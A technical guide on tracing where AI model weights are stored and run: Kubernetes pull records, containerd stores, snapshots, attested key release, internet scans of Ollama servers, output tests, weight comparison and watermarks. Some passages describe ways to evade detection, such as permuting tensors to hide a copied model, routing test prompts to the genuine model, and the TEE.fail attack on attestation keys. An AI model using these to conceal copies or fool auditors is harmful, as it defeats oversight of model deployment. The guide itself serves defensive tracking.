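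By default, the kubelet does not check credentials for images it did not pull itself. A new team's workload can therefore start using a preloaded image without any request to the registry, so the image can leave even less in the registry's log than one pulled earlier. Operators can extend the check to preloaded images with the stricter AlwaysVerify setting. The registry would then record the first use under each set of credentials, but preloaded images would no longer start if the node could not reach the registry.

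### What a missing pull record shows

Kubernetes itself treats a missing record as the sign of a preloaded image. According to Kubernetes' *pullmanager*, the documentation of the code involved, an image counts as pulled by the kubelet if the node has either kind of record for it. This is a sensible rule for access control, but weak evidence about how a copy arrived. A record can be missing for several other reasons:

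| Why the record is missing | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|
| Someone imported the image, or it came with the disk | no download of the layers by this node in any log |
| Someone pulled it with a command that bypasses the kubelet | a download in the registry's or a peer's log |
| The node had the image before the feature was first on | the date of the node's upgrade to version 1.35 |
| Someone turned the feature off for a time | changes to the kubelet's configuration |
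| Someone deleted the folder of records | no records for older images of any kind |

The upgrade will be a common cause of missing records for some time. When a kubelet first runs with the feature on, it has no records, so it treats every image on the node as preloaded. If a node moved from version 1.34 to 1.35 in March, a missing record doesn't show whether an image that was there before March was preloaded or pulled. Turning the feature off and on again can leave the same gap.

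A pull record also does not prove that the node downloaded the weights. The kubelet writes one after any successful pull request, even if the runtime already had every layer. If an operator preloads a model and runs it under the `Always` pull policy, the first start should create an ordinary pull record. Cloning can also produce misleading records, because if a snapshot includes the kubelet's folder, every machine made from it starts with the original machine's records.

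On GKE, Kubernetes can report pulling an image that was already on a preloaded disk. In Google Cloud's sample output, it "successfully pulled" such an image in 0.88 seconds. Downloading a 10 GB model in that time would require a connection of about 91 gigabits per second, so a time that short for a model that large suggests a local copy. Google Cloud recommends a more reliable source, the gcfs-snapshotter log, which gives the percentage of each image that came from the preloaded disk.

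The containerd runtime labels everything it pulls with the source registry and repository, according to its *Content Flow* document. An image with this label but no kubelet record may have come from a manual pull, or from a disk that someone cloned after a pull. If the label is also missing, the image is more likely to have been imported from a file. A missing record, a missing label and no logged transfer together make a good case for preloading, provided the logs go back to the node's creation.

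### Inspecting a machine

An inspection should begin by copying the kubelet's records and the runtime's lists to another machine. Saving them on the node could fill its disk, which makes the kubelet delete images, starting with those unused the longest. A preloaded model that nobody has started would be among the first deleted. The investigator should also avoid restarting the kubelet before copying its records, because the kubelet cleans up unfinished records when it starts.

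The next step is to compare each place that could hold weights with the list of digests:

| Place | How to search it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| containerd's images | list them in every namespace | manifest digests |
| containerd's stored layers | run "ctr content ls", or list the files | layer digests |
| containerd's unpacked layers | find files of the right size and hash them | digests of weight files |
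| Hugging Face caches | list the "blobs" folder of each model | digests of weight files |
| Attached disks and shared volumes | find files of the right size and hash them | digests of weight files |
| Snapshots, disk images and unattached disks | attach a copy to a clean machine and search it | all of these |

Containerd keeps a separate list of images for each namespace. Kubernetes uses the namespace "k8s.io", and according to RKE2's documentation, the kubelet cannot see images in any other. A search of Kubernetes' images would therefore miss a model if someone had imported it into a different namespace.

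The stored layers are the quickest to check. On a standard Linux installation, containerd keeps them under /var/lib/containerd, in files named by their digests. The investigator can compare the names first, then hash only the matching files to confirm that nobody has altered them. The listing command also shows how long each item has been there. A digest in a label does not show that the node holds a copy. In containerd's example, the index for the Redis database lists manifests for eight types of computer, but the node has only the one it needs.

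If the weights are in a compressed archive, containerd's label gives the hash of the uncompressed archive, not the weight file, so the investigator has to find and hash the unpacked file. Containerd calls its folders of unpacked layers "snapshots", but they are unrelated to disk snapshots.

Some nodes keep only the unpacked layers. This is the default on Talos, a version of Linux for Kubernetes clusters, according to its developer, Sidero Labs. A search of such a node's stored files for layer digests would find nothing, even while the node was serving the model.

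A node that runs Docker may also have images hidden in an old store. Mirantis' *containerd image store* explains that when an operator switches Docker to a different storage system, images in the old one stay on disk but Docker can no longer use them. Docker would not list these images, so the investigator has to search the disk directly.

Hugging Face's cache is in each user's home directory by default, so one machine can have several. Each model's folder has a subfolder for every version that someone has downloaded, but these usually contain links to shared files. Two versions with identical weights therefore mean one copy, not two. Hugging Face also describes two features that may help after someone has deleted a model:

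- The library keeps lock files outside the model's own folder, in paths that include the repository's name and the file's hash. If someone deleted only the model's folder, these may still show which weights the machine once fetched.
- A small record marks files that the library looked for and did not find in a particular version. It is inside the model's folder, so it survives only if someone deleted the large files alone.

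The library can also cache pieces of files in a separate store of up to 10 GB by default. Deleting a model from the main cache may leave some of its weights in that store, as pieces that would not match the digest of the whole file.

On GKE, the path to a preloaded data disk includes the name of its disk image, so an investigator can identify the image and then find any other machines that use it. A cluster can also use a disk image from a different Google Cloud project. The search should therefore include each image's permissions, to find which other projects could make disks from it.

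To inspect a snapshot, the investigator has to make a new disk from it and attach that disk, which creates another copy of the weights. The investigator should record the new disk and delete it afterwards. The same applies to any weight files copied as evidence.

To look for converted or quantised versions whose digests are not on the list, the investigator can list every file larger than about a gigabyte and account for each one.

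### What automatic clean-up removes

Clusters delete unused images automatically, so a node that has no copy today may have had one last week. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the kubelet looks for unused images every five minutes. If disk usage is above an upper limit, it deletes images until usage falls to a lower limit. Operators can also set a maximum age for unused images. Without one, an unused model can stay on a large disk indefinitely. The kubelet resets this age to zero whenever it restarts, so an unused image on a node that restarts every week would never reach a ten-day limit.

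When the kubelet deletes an image, it also deletes its record of the pull, so the records cover only images still on the node. After a deletion, the best evidence that the node had the model is usually in logs stored off the node or in a disk snapshot taken before the deletion.

Removing an image from the list does not always remove its weights. containerd's *Garbage Collection* explains that containerd deletes stored content only when nothing refers to it. In the earlier example of the faulty customer-support model, someone had repackaged the 40 GB layer, a91e, under a second manifest. A node with both packages would keep the layer after the company deleted the original, because the second manifest still refers to it. A program can also place a temporary hold on content, by default for 24 hours, or label it so that containerd never deletes it.

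Many preloaded copies are outside the reach of these clean-ups:

| Copy | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image on a node | the kubelet, when the disk is full or the image reaches the age limit |
| Image that RKE2 imported from an archive file | only a person, because RKE2 protects it from the kubelet |
| Hugging Face cache on the node's disk | a person or script, or deletion of the disk |
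| Files downloaded inside a container | the kubelet, when it deletes the container |
| GKE's preloaded disk | GKE, when it deletes the node |
| Snapshot or disk image | a person, or a deletion rule that someone has set up |

The last row is the most important for a recall, because a snapshot can supply new copies long after the nodes have deleted theirs. GKE cannot change the preloaded disk on an existing node, so to replace a faulty model the operator has to make a new disk image and a new group of nodes.

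### One pull and 50 machines

Suppose a company discovers on 12 October that a model it uses to summarise documents is faulty. The weights fill one layer of 30 GB, with a digest beginning e5b7. The company's registry keeps its logs for a year, but they show only one download of that layer. The cloud provider's records of machines and disks add the rest of these invented entries:

| Time | Record | Entry |
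|---|---|---|
| 14 April, 10:20 | registry | full download of e5b7 by the account "image-builder" |
| 14 April, 11:05 | cloud provider | new snapshot of the builder machine's disk |
| 14 April, 11:30 | cloud provider | deletion of the builder machine and its disk |
| 8 July, 15:40 | cloud provider | one new disk from the snapshot |
| 6 October, 08:00 to 08:06 | cloud provider | 50 new disks from the snapshot, each attached to a new node |

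The cloud provider's entries show that the copy on the builder machine survived in the snapshot after the machine disappeared in April, and that 51 disks have since been created from that snapshot. From the registry's evidence alone, the company might conclude that the only copy outside the registry disappeared with the machine.

The company then inspects the 50 nodes. On each one, containerd lists layer e5b7 with the company's registry as its source and an age of 181 days. The nodes are six days old, so none can have pulled it. Containerd's database came with the disk, and the listed source and age describe the builder's pull in April. The kubelets have no record of pulling the image, which fits this account. The hash of the unpacked weight file matches on every node. Hashing takes about 30 seconds per node at a reading speed of 1 GB per second, so there is little reason to check only a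 sample.

The nodes made no requests to the registry on 6 October because the workload specifies the image by the tag "v3", which makes IfNotPresent the default pull policy. Under the Always policy, the registry would have received about 50 manifest requests that morning, with no layer requests after them. Those requests would have led the company to the nodes but not to the snapshot. If the registry had kept its logs for only 90 days, the record of the April download would have expired in mid-July, and a search would have found no pulls.

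The disk from 8 July is still in the account but isn't attached to any machine. An engineer made it for a test and forgot about it. It also holds a copy of the model, which the company would never have found by inspecting running machines. The company therefore has 52 copies outside the registry: 50 on the nodes, one on this disk and one in the snapshot.

It is less certain that the weights are physically in 52 places. A cloud disk is often on storage elsewhere in the data centre, not inside the machine that uses it. *How Soon is Now?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, describes "lazy loading", which fetches each part of an image only when something reads it, as the common way to fill a new disk. Before the inspection, the disk of a node that had never started the model might have listed the file while most of its bytes were still in the provider's central storage. Hashing the file would have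 fetched them. This makes no difference to a recall, because any of the nodes could start the model at once. It could matter if a rule restricts where the weights may be stored, and the company would then need the provider to say where the data was.

The order of deletion also matters. If the company deletes the image from the 50 nodes but keeps the snapshot, the next node to join the cluster will already have the faulty model on its disk.

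## Showing that a model was loaded and run

A weight file on a disk shows only that the machine could have run the model. The company that found its faulty summarising model on 50 nodes would want to know which of them had run it, because customers may have relied on the summaries. The operator's logs can often show this. If nobody will hand over logs, an investigator has to examine the service from outside, which is usually better for identifying the model than the machine.

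### What an operator's own records show

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods and keeps a status record for each pod. The record contains the node's name, the time each container started and the ID of its image, usually with a digest. If the weights are inside that image, the record links that exact image to one machine at one time. If the container holds only vLLM, which then loads the weights from a volume or a hub, the digest identifies only vLLM. The investigator then has to find the model's path in the start command and hash the file there.

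These records are short-lived. Kubernetes deletes the status record along with the pod, and it keeps events, such as the notice that a container started, for only an hour by default. An investigation that starts days later depends on whether the operator copied the records to central storage.

The model server's log shows whether the weights finished loading. As in the phi-4 test, vLLM's loading entry has no digest, and the operator can choose any name for the model in the start command. Request logs are the best evidence that the model answered anyone. They usually record the chosen name, the time and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

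GPU monitoring records how busy each chip was and how much memory it used, but this does not identify the model. Memory use is a poor clue because vLLM by default reserves about 90% of a GPU's memory whatever the model's size. The readings are still useful for checking a server's logs because they come from a separate system. If the logs show thousands of requests answered while the GPU was idle, the logs and the readings cannot both be right. A busy GPU with no recorded workload means that a record is missing.

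| Record | Link to a digest | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pod status, weights inside the image | direct | cluster administrators |
| Pod status, weights stored separately | through the path in the start command | cluster administrators, or anyone who can replace the file |
| Model server's log | through a path or name | administrators of the node |
| Request log | through a name | administrators of the server or of the log storage |
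| GPU monitoring | none | administrators of the monitoring system |

Copying each record to storage that the node's administrators cannot change makes all of them more reliable.

Suppose the company with the summarising model has central logs for 6 to 12 October. They show that the container started on 46 of the 50 nodes, the weights finished loading on 45, and 31 answered at least one request. The company has to review the answers from those 31 nodes. Suppose GPU monitoring also shows that one of the four nodes without a container was busy for three hours on the night of 9 October. Someone may have started the model there by hand, outside Kubernetes, so the company should examine that node's command history before it limits the review to 31 nodes.

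### Tying an approved version to a deployment

Many organisations keep these records in different systems, under different names. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one log for all of them. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was answering customers that day and who had approved it.

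In this design, software adds an event to the log at each step, such as when a version is approved, a deployment ends, settings change or a user makes a request. Every event has fields for a model ID and a deployment ID, so an investigator can start from a disputed answer, find the deployment that produced it and work back to the version and its approval.

The organisation chooses the model ID, so to link it to a digest, the investigator needs another event that gives the file's checksum, which the training tools can record. The deployment event comes from the software that installed the model, so it shows which version that software was meant to install. If someone later replaced the file on the node, the log would still show the approved version. Operators can make a replaced file easier to detect by having the server hash the weight files at every start and add the digest to the log.

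To reveal tampering, the log links its events in a chain:

hₙ = SHA-256(eventₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each event's hash is computed from the event's content and the previous event's hash, so changing an old event breaks the chain from that point on. Ojewale and colleagues provide a small program that recomputes the hashes and finds the first mismatch.

The chain does not protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can change an event and recompute every later hash, or remove the latest events and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures or an outside timestamping service. A simpler precaution is to send the latest hash to another organisation every day. Anyone who then rewrote last week's events would produce a chain that did not match the saved hashes.

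The program can also store a hash of each request and response. If a customer has kept an answer, the company can hash that text and search for a match without having stored everyone's conversations. The search fails if the text has changed at all, for example because an application reformatted the answer before showing it.

### Encrypted weights and key release

Ordinary logs are of limited use to a developer that sends a closed model to a customer's data centre, because the customer's administrators control those logs. Key release produces a record outside the administrators' control. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves what software it is running.

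NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a Kubernetes cluster:

1. The developer signs the serving software, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The developer's partners register reference values, which describe the approved software and hardware settings.
3. Kubernetes starts the pod inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's owner cannot read it.
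4. The pod requests the key. The key service's verifier replies with a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
5. The processor and GPU produce an attestation, a signed statement of their state and of the software that started. It includes the nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one.
6. The verifier compares the attestation with the reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates, among other things.
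7. The key service sends the key over a secure channel, and the pod decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, this protection covers the weights in CPU memory, in GPU memory and on the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The main advantage for a tracer is that it no longer matters how the encrypted file reached the machine. Whether it came from a cache, another node, a snapshot or a hand-carried disk, it is useless without the key. If the company had encrypted its summarising model, the 50 nodes would still have received it from the snapshot without any registry requests, but the key service would have logged a key release for each of the 46 starts.

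#### What the log contains

Amazon offers its cloud customers a version of this. In September 2025 it extended attestation to ordinary virtual machines on its EC2 service, so that customers can restrict the use of a key to machines running approved software (AWS, 2025). When such a machine requests decryption, AWS encrypts the result so that only that machine can read it.

CloudTrail, which also logs pulls from Amazon's registry, records these requests. According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, the entry for an attested request has an extra field with information from the attestation. If the request came from an enclave, an isolated area within a virtual machine, the entry identifies the enclave. An entry without the extra field is a warning sign because it means somebody used the key without attestation.

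The entry identifies a key but not the file it decrypts, so the developer needs a different key for each version of the model to tell from the log which version a machine decrypted. An entry also doesn't show how long the model ran. A server that starts once and answers questions for six months may produce one entry, the same as a server that crashes a second after receiving the key.

Some decrypted copies might not produce an entry. In a GPU-to-GPU transfer like Runway's, the new worker would not need to request the key. The developer therefore has to limit approval to software that blocks or logs such transfers.

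#### What has to hold

The log covers every use of the model only if three conditions hold.

The first is that nobody has an unencrypted copy. This rules out open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer has to account for its own training machines, backups and test servers, since a copy from any of them will run without a key. The approved software also must not save the decrypted weights or send them elsewhere. Attestation confirms which software started, but somebody still has to check that the software does neither.

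The hardware also has to be secure. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, extracts secret keys from recent server processors using a device placed between the processor and its memory. These can include the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker imitate an approved machine and collect the decryption key. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer has if it runs the model in its own building.

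Even on sound hardware, a machine can keep passing attestation after an intruder changes its software. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a machine's measurements describe its state when it started. Changes made while the machine is running affect the measurements only after a restart, and only if the changes survive it.

Finally, the log's value as evidence depends on whether it is intact and who controls it. If the company running the model also administers the key service, it can alter the release conditions or stop the logging. The evidence is stronger if the developer or a third party runs the service.

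#### From a key to a digest

A key release shows that approved software was able to decrypt a model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to record which weights the software then loaded. When the model starts, the protected environment hashes the weights and signs the result:

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

A regulator who has the expected hash can check the signature without seeing the weights. The hash also covers any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Hardware attestations are slow, so the system makes one at the start to certify a temporary signing key, then uses that key for later signatures, which tie individual answers to the measured model. It also hashes the weights only once and can sign a whole batch of answers with a single signature. These signatures link a hash to a run more directly than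 any other record in this section.

#### Systems in use

Key release has moved beyond research. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its open-source design to May 2026. That year NVIDIA also announced that Google's Gemini 3.0, protected by this kind of hardware, was available in preview on Dell servers in customers' own buildings. SpaceXAI plans to offer its models in the same way. NVIDIA's commercial explanation is that customers want to keep their data on machines they control, but developers do not want to give them the weights.

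People who use a model over the internet do not yet get this evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that none offered attested answers through its model interface, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology. Ansari expects that providing attested answers would take two to three years. Providers could instead give a mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer, which would not depend on trusted hardware, but Ansari estimates that this is five to ten years away.

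Ansari also rated attestation against 12 types of adversary, made by combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as developer or user. Attestation was adequate against two types, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, and it did not apply to the other three. None of the 20 methods in the review was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A government with an unencrypted copy would have no reason to contact the key service.

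### Scanning the internet for model servers

Anyone can see which models some servers have. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the usual Docker command for starting it opens it to the network, as do the instructions in many tutorials. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then use it.

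To find these servers, researchers try to connect to port 11434, Ollama's default, at every IPv4 address. When a server responds, they request its list of models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this every day for a year, except for three days when collection failed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a similar project with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

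| | Xu and colleagues | SentinelLABS |
|---|---|---|
| Days of scanning | 362, from February 2025 to February 2026 | 293 |
| Total found | 152,137 IP addresses | 175,108 hosts |
| Seen only once | 26.4% (on a single day) | 36% (in a single observation) |
| Most common model family | Llama | Llama |
| Second most common | Qwen2 | Qwen2 |

The totals overstate the number of machines with models at any one time. On the last day of their study, Xu and colleagues found 16,059 servers, about a tenth of their total. They saw half of the addresses on five days or fewer, and each day about 770 addresses appeared and a similar number disappeared. A home computer whose internet provider gives it a new address every week could count as 52 servers in a year.

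An investigator therefore needs a scan from the right date. The public data from Xu and colleagues would not help, because they withheld individual addresses to protect the servers' owners. The investigator would have to run a new scan or ask a company that keeps old ones.

#### What a listing proves

A listing shows that a server reported having a model stored. Ollama can also report which models are in memory, which is better evidence of use, but Xu and colleagues did not request this. SentinelLABS measured the proportion of hosts serving a model when scanned. This was high among small cloud providers and lower on home and telecom networks, where hosts had more models on average but ran them only some of the time. A scan of stored models would probably overstate use most on home machines.

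The model names in the list are weak evidence. Ollama lets users copy a model under a new name. On an open server, strangers can also do this, download new models or delete existing ones, so the owner may not have chosen the models there. Some apparent servers are decoys that security companies set up to study attackers, and these can return any list.

Ollama's reply also contains a digest for each model, which is more useful than the name, but it is the digest of Ollama's own package. Most copies are also quantised. SentinelLABS found that 72% were four-bit versions, which take up about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit ones. The tracer's list of digests therefore has to include the versions in Ollama's library.

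Xu and colleagues requested only the server's model list and software version. Sending the server a question would be better proof that the model runs, but it would mean using someone else's computer without permission.

A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model isn't being run. These scans miss servers that are behind firewalls or logins, use other ports or have only an IPv6 address. They also look for only one program. Companies that serve large models to customers more often use other software, such as vLLM, behind a login, so the scans mostly find models run by careless or casual operators.

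### Testing which model answers

If a service gives no information about its model, an investigator can ask it questions and compare the answers with those of a known model. Language models choose words partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence, and the investigator has to compare the distributions of many answers from each.

One way to do this is to send the same prompt many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings, and count how often each begins its answer with a particular word. If the two are the same model, the proportions should differ only by chance. Suppose the true proportions are p and q, and the investigator accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each side is approximately

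n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The difference is squared in the denominator, so small differences are expensive to detect. These invented proportions show the effect:

| What the service is running | Known copy | Service | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 50% | 20% | 36 |
| A quantised version of the same model | 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |
| The same model, but an unrelated one for a tenth of requests | 50% | 47% | about 4,350 |

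A practical test would use many prompts and whole answers, which provide more information than a single word. It would still be fairly easy to show that a service is running a completely different model, and much harder to show that it has quantised the right one or occasionally substitutes a cheaper one. Accusing a company would also require lower error rates. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% and misses to 1% takes about four times as many answers.

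The test can establish that two sets of answers differ, but not why. Hidden instructions, a content filter or different settings can change the answers of an unmodified model. The investigator can estimate how much by testing other services known to run the same weights. A service that detects the test could also send the test questions to the genuine model and other users' questions to a different one.

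A fine-tuned model gives different answers from the original, so a test for an exact match will correctly report a difference but will not show that one model came from the other. To show that, the investigator needs a feature that survives further training.

One such feature is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers choose it before training, and neither fine-tuning nor quantising normally changes it. An investigator can also test it from outside by sending unusual words, computer code and several languages, then comparing the token counts with those of known tokenizers. Services charge by the token, and all four providers in Ansari's review report the number of tokens in each request. Hidden instructions add to each count, but if they stay the same, they don't affect the differences between counts. A match on many varied texts is strong evidence that two models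 share a tokenizer, but weaker evidence that they share weights, because a developer can train a new model with somebody else's tokenizer.

#### How Cursor's model was identified

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from another company's weights. Users noticed references to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. After they pressed Cursor, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

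The clue seems to have been an identifier that Cursor forgot to hide. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that a developer found "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" while debugging Cursor's interface. The "rl" apparently stands for reinforcement learning, which Cursor used in the last stage of training. BestHub also reports that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. That account is secondhand, but Cursor's confirmation makes it plausible.

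A search for digests could not have shown that Cursor's model was built on Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the open weights further on a large collection of code before the reinforcement learning, so the files would have been entirely different. Cursor said, either to eWeek's reporters or publicly, that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor could have changed the identifier in a few minutes, which would have left investigators with only the tokenizer and perhaps some similarities in the answers. Cursor could have explained those in other ways.

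### Comparing altered weights

An investigator who obtains the weight file of a suspected copy can compare its weights with the original's, which works much better than testing the model's answers. Fine-tuning changes the file's digest, but the weights still resemble the originals.

A simple measure is cosine similarity. The investigator takes the same tensor from both models, treats each version as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates

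cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the numbers in unrelated models behave like random draws centred on zero, the result for two lists of d numbers typically deviates from 0 by 1/√d. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, so the typical deviation is about 0.00024.

Suppose that the changes to a copy are unrelated to the original numbers, and that their overall size is r times that of the original. The similarity is then about 1/√(1 + r²). The sizes below are illustrative:

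| Change to the copy | r | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| Rounding from quantisation | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Very heavy further training | 1 | 0.71 |
| None, because the models are unrelated | – | usually within 0.0005 of 0 |

Even very heavy training leaves a similarity thousands of times larger than chance would produce. False matches should therefore be extremely rare, although real weights are not perfectly random. Some small tensors start from the same values in every model, so they will look alike even in unrelated models. The investigator should use the large tensors and set the threshold by comparing models known to be unrelated.

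Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this simple comparison without harming the model. Part of each layer in a typical language model multiplies its input x by one tensor, applies a fixed function f, and multiplies the result by a second tensor. The order of the values in between is arbitrary. If P is a reordering, then

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

The model on the right gives the same answers, but its tensors no longer line up with the originals, so their similarity falls to almost zero. The investigator can match each row of one tensor to the most similar row of the other before comparing them. Another option is to compare quantities that reordering doesn't change, such as the tensors' singular values, which describe how strongly a tensor stretches its inputs in different directions. A match in these quantities is weaker evidence because they contain less information about the individual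 numbers.

Similar weights show that two models have a common ancestor, but not which model came first. Two companies that fine-tune the same Llama model will produce similar weights even if neither copied the other. Dated training records or digests can show which model came first.

The method cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may behave much like the old one, but its weights have a separate origin. Whether the new model counts as a copy is a legal question that can't be settled by comparing weights.

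### Watermarks

A developer can also mark a model in advance with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's answers or weights that the developer can later recognise.

In a common watermark for text, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the serving software slightly favours one half. Readers do not notice, but the developer can count the favoured tokens. In ordinary text, about half the tokens should be favoured ones. If 130 out of 200 are, the count is 4.24 standard deviations above the expected 100, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. If someone then rewrites half of the text, the expected count falls to 115, which ordinary text would reach by chance about once in 60 texts.

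The serving software adds this kind of mark, so a thief who has the weights can avoid it by running them with different software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also warns that fairly simple changes can remove or forge the marks on AI-generated content. Forgery matters as much as removal, because a forged mark could make an innocent company appear to be running a stolen model.

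To put a mark in the weights themselves, the developer can train the model to give secret answers to a few secret prompts. Suppose there are ten such prompts, and an unmarked model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer to each. If the developer requires at least three correct answers, the chance of a false match is about one in eight million. The spare prompts allow for some damage:

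| Chance that each secret answer survives fine-tuning | Chance of missing a marked copy |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 5% |
| 20% | about 68% |

These figures assume that each answer survives or disappears independently, but a round of fine-tuning might erase most of them together, which would make the results less predictable. Marks may be fragile, since Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a kind of training that removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Secret answers involve a different kind of training, so they may be more or less durable than unlearning. A developer should fine-tune and quantise a marked model before release and measure how many answers survive.

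Watermarks can show whose copy of a model leaked, which comparing weights often cannot. If a developer gives ten partners the same model, all ten copies have the same digest, so a leaked file could have come from any of them. If each copy has its own secret prompts, the leaked model's responses to them show which partner's copy it is. But the partners could compare their files to look for the differences, and the developer has to keep a reliable record of which copy went to which partner.

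### How closely the evidence locates a model

Methods that identify a model well may provide no information about the machine:

| Evidence | What it identifies | Where it places the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pod status, weights inside the image | the exact package | one node |
| Key-release log | the version encrypted with that key | the machine or enclave that passed attestation |
| Signed hash of the weights | the exact weights | the protected environment that signed it |
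| Internet scan | the name and digest that the server reports | an IP address |
| Interface test or text watermark | the probable model or family | the service that gave the answers |
| Comparison of weights | a common ancestor | wherever the investigator obtained the file |

Even the most precise evidence that a model was run may not identify the building where it ran. An attestation shows that a genuine chip signed a statement, but not where the chip is. The operator or cloud provider has to supply the location from its own equipment records.

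An IP address may not show where a model ran, because the machine at that address may only forward requests to a GPU somewhere else. Databases that map addresses to countries also contain errors, especially for cloud providers. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of its results, depending on the method, so in those cases an investigator might not know whom to ask.

Commercial services sometimes let customers choose a region, and some log the choice. Ansari points out that these logs show where the provider accepted and routed a request, not which hardware produced the answer. A regulator checking that a model runs only in approved countries would need evidence from the machines as well.

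The time a model takes to answer rarely shows where it is running. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if an answer begins within 10 milliseconds, the machine is at most 1,000 km away. But large models often take 200 milliseconds or more to begin, and in that time a signal could travel to the other side of the world and back. The leaked identifier in Cursor's interface connected Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 but didn't show whose GPUs were running it. An investigator would have needed records from Cursor or its hosting companies to find out.

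## Building a register of copies and testing it

The company with the faulty summarising model had to work outwards from one registry entry to find 52 copies. With a register of copies, which lists every place that holds an organisation's weights, most of this searching is done in advance. Regulators may also expect a register, since METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, includes tracking all copies of a developer's weights. The register can be a simple database table. Keeping it accurate is harder, because caches, peers and snapshots create copies that nobody enters by hand.

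### What an entry contains

Each entry describes one stored copy. For the forgotten disk in the summarising model's case, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weight layer | e5b7… |
| Version | summarising model, v3 |
| Location | an unattached disk in the company's cloud account |
| How it arrived | from the snapshot of 14 April |
| Date of arrival | 8 July, 15:40 |
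| Person responsible | the engineer who made the disk |
| Evidence | the cloud provider's log, and a hash of the file |
| Last confirmed | 12 October |
| Status | present |

Some of the information for the register is available when a team selects a model. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the exact release, where the team got the model, any licence restrictions and who is responsible for it in production. The "how it arrived" field is the most useful in a recall because it links each copy to its source. Anyone who finds a faulty snapshot can use it to look up every disk made from that snapshot.

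The organisation also has to decide what counts as one copy. Dragonfly's client delivers a large file by creating a hard link, which is a second name for the bytes already in its cache (Dragonfly, 2025). If the destination is on a different file system, the client copies the file instead. The same command can therefore leave either one copy or two on a machine. On Linux, a scan can distinguish these cases by checking inode numbers, because two hard links to one file have the same number.

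Versions of a model in Hugging Face's cache usually share files, but on Windows machines without symbolic links, each version may have its own copy of the same file, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. It is simplest to count stored files rather than names or versions, and to treat a volume shared by 30 nodes as one copy with 30 readers.

### Making new copies leave a record

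Each step in building a register involves a choice with its own cost:

| Step | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identify versions | deploy models by digest instead of tag | someone has to update every deployment at each release |
| Control arrivals | send all pulls through one registry that requires a login | an outage can stop new nodes from starting |
| Follow internal copying | collect cache and peer logs centrally | set-up work, and a store of personal data to protect |
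| Cover manual imports | require an entry for each one | slower imports, and reliance on staff |
| Check the machines | scan them on a schedule | disk reads, and access to every machine |
| Track deletions | confirm each one before changing the entry | another scan |
| Set retention | keep records for longer than faults take to appear | more storage |

Using digests prevents one label from covering several sets of weights. If updating every deployment is too much work, Harbor can make tags immutable, so that "v3" always refers to the same manifest in that registry. The register should keep its own list of digests either way. Qi and colleagues describe Harbor policies that automatically delete versions nobody has released. Nodes may still have copies of a version after its manifest is deleted.

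An organisation can send all pulls through one registry by blocking its clusters from connecting directly to outside hubs and giving each team or node its own credentials. The firewall's log of blocked connections then shows which programs still try to download weights directly. In Harbor, the organisation can let engineers push models and limit serving programs to pulling them. Harbor can also block pulls of unsigned models, so signing a new version is a convenient time to add it to the register.

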